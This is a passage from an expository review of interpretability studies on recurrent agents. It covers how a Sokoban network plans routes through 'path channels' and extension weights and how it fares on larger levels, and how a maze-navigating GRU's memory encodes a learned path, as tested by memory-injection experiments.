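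### Levels larger than any in training

The network's recurrent layers apply the same weights at every square, so they can run on a board of any size. The output layers have a separate weight for every value at each of the 100 squares, so they only work on boards of that size. To test the network on larger levels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layers with probes that predict the agent's next action from the top recurrent layer's memory at each square. They combined the predictions over the board using the average, the maximum and the share of squares with a positive prediction.

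They fitted this replacement on 3,000 levels of the usual size, and it agreed with the original output layers on 77.9 percent of moves in new levels of medium difficulty. If every disagreement made the attempt fail, a 30-step solution would succeed only about once in 1,800 attempts, so most disagreements must be harmless, for example because two moves are equally good or because the agent can step back.

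With its recurrent weights unchanged, the network then played levels from a public collection. Some of them had more than four boxes.

| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Percent solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 by 10 | 486 | 221 | 45 |
| More than 10 squares in one dimension | 203 | 38 | 19 |
| More than 10 squares in both dimensions | 484 | 64 | 13 |

One of the solved levels measures 13 by 17. The two largest measure 18 by 21 and 14 by 27, each nearly four times the area of a training level.

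The successes are concentrated in easy sets. Without extra thinking steps, the network solved 56 levels that exceed 10 squares in both dimensions in three sets (Sokoban Jr. 1, Sokoban Jr. 2 and Simple Sokoban). That is about half of the large levels in those sets, and it solved only three of some 370 in the others. Size can't be the only obstacle, because the network also failed on more than half of the levels that fit within 10 by 10. These levels come from a different source than the training levels, and they may need longer solutions. Extra thinking steps sometimes helped. The network needed 128 of them to solve one level, but after 32 it could no longer solve another.

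The memory's code for the next action still works on some boards of unfamiliar size. The next-action probes were frozen, meaning they were not refitted on large levels. The network's design partly explains this success, because it uses the same weights at every square, so a value probably means the same thing in the fifteenth column as in the fifth. But the design doesn't guarantee that the network can construct a route longer than any it needed in training, or that its summary of the whole grid stays useful when the grid grows.

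The counts are much weaker evidence about the plan itself, because they depend on a readout of the next move, close to the output, whereas the interesting claim concerns box moves up to 50 steps away. Taufeeque and colleagues report neither F1 for the box-direction probe nor steering scores on the larger levels. We also can't tell from a failed level whether the plan was wrong or the replacement readout misread a good one. Running the original output layers on the small levels from the same collection would at least show how much the replacement reduces performance.

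A set of artificial levels tests the effect of route length more cleanly. The agent has to push boxes from the left side to the right through a series of winding lanes, a simple task that requires long routes. The network solved every level up to 15 by 15 and none from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete route.

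### The plan in the weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same trained network, helps explain the abrupt failure at 16 by 16. It traced the plan through the network's weights. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state, each of which holds one value per square, and labeled 59 of them "path channels". A high value in a box-right channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later move right.

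The network builds a route in several stages:

- Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels next to the boxes and targets.
- "Extension" weights pass this activation from square to square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until the two pieces meet. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning.
- Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase a dead end so that another route can grow.
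- When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers cut the weights between the box-down and box-right channels, two competing routes both stayed active. In a 20 by 20 level, the researchers changed the negative values near a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. This result comes from only one level, but unlike the success counts, it comes from intervening on the plan in an unfamiliar setting.

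If, as this account holds, activation has to travel further on a large board, stronger extension weights might keep a long route from fading. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 let the network solve the winding levels up to 25 by 25, and multiplying them by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level. The network therefore seems to have failed originally because it couldn't keep the route active for long enough, not because its code had changed meaning. The leaky bracket cell failed on long brackets for a similar reason.

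The researchers tested which channels carry the plan from one step to the next by erasing only what a channel had kept from the previous step and letting the network recompute the rest. Erasing this memory in the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing it in the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5 percent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3 percent.

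Most of this memory is in the hidden state rather than the cell state. Fixing the cell state at its average at the start of every move lowered performance by 21 percent, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level.

Directly editing path channels steered the agent somewhat better than the probes had. This comparison uses the lenient score, which counts any alternative action.

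| What the edit changes | Probe | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Agent movement | 20.7 | 53.2 |

For boxes, the difference is within the margin of error. For the agent it is large, which suggests that much of the agent-direction probe's low effect came from the probe itself, not from the network hardly using that information. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. In addition, the agent's channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, but the test included moves where it was. A failed edit along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a variable.

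Edits to the channels that hold the next action succeeded about 99 percent of the time. This is a useful check of the labels, but it provides little evidence about planning because these channels lie just before the output.

The weights also show that the network uses a proxy for the shorter route: it favors the route whose two pieces connect first. In ordinary levels, this is usually the shorter one. The memory apparently doesn't store the length of each route, even though training penalizes every step. The researchers used this proxy to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

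The account is incomplete because 21 of the 96 channels have no clear label. But the researchers found the same extension and competition mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting weights.

### A memory of the maze

The Sokoban network sees the whole board, but a navigation agent with a narrow view has to remember where it has been. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a GRU to find a goal in 10 by 10 mazes while seeing only the 3 by 3 squares around it. Whenever it reached the goal, they put it back at the start but left its memory unchanged. Its score depended on the length of its last path, which rewarded exploring once and then using what it remembered.

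After a few rounds in a maze, the agent settled into a good path, and its memory cycled through the same values on every round. To relate the memory to the path, Li and Liu turned each path into a small grayscale picture. They looked for the most correlated pairs of weighted sums, one of memory values and one of pixels. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.8.

Some of that correlation comes from the actions alone. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed random memory states that would produce the same actions as the trained agent. These states also correlated highly with the pictures, but only in about the first three pairs.

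Both papers report an injection experiment. The researchers took the memory from a run that had settled into a good path and gave it to the agent at the start of a new run. In some versions, they replaced part of that memory with random values.

| Memory at the start | Typical steps until the path settles |
|---|---|
| Empty | 250 |
| Complete memory from a settled run | 50 |
| Correlated directions kept, the rest randomized | 50 |
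| Correlated directions randomized, the rest kept | 250 |

In the last two rows, randomizing most of the memory did no harm, while randomizing a smaller part removed the whole benefit, so general disturbance can't explain the loss. The correlated directions evidently hold what the agent needs to skip its exploration. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the other directions are irrelevant doesn't follow, because the network might restore them from the intact ones within a few steps. In most of their tests, a disturbed memory did return quickly to its loop.

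The two papers share a first author and report the same peaks for the same kind of agent, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The 2026 paper finds similar memory loops in plain recurrent networks and Mamba models, including ones that play video games, but it reports the injection test only for the GRU in mazes.

The network had not been trained on the mazes it was tested in. Li and Liu discarded the training mazes after every round of training, and on 10,000 unseen mazes the agent reached the goal 96 percent of the time. But the injected memory almost certainly came from the same maze where the agent then had to use it. The 2025 paper describes the interventions as taking place in "the same or similar mazes", and a memory of a different random layout could hardly have saved 200 steps of exploration. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can store and reuse a solution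 to an unfamiliar maze, but it doesn't show that the solution helps in a different maze.

The unseen mazes are also a milder test than the large Sokoban levels. They have the same size, obstacle density and narrow view as the training mazes, so they are new examples rather than a clear domain shift. Tests on larger mazes or long corridors would show whether the same directions still encode the path when it is longer than those in training.

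A faster run also doesn't show what the memory contains. It could be the goal's position, a map of the obstacles or just a list of turns, since any of these would save exploration. Researchers could distinguish them by injecting the settled memory and then blocking one square of the learned path. An agent with only a list of turns should run into the obstacle or lose its way, while one that remembers the goal's position should still head towards it. An agent with a map should take the shortest detour, even through squares it had seen but never used on the final path.
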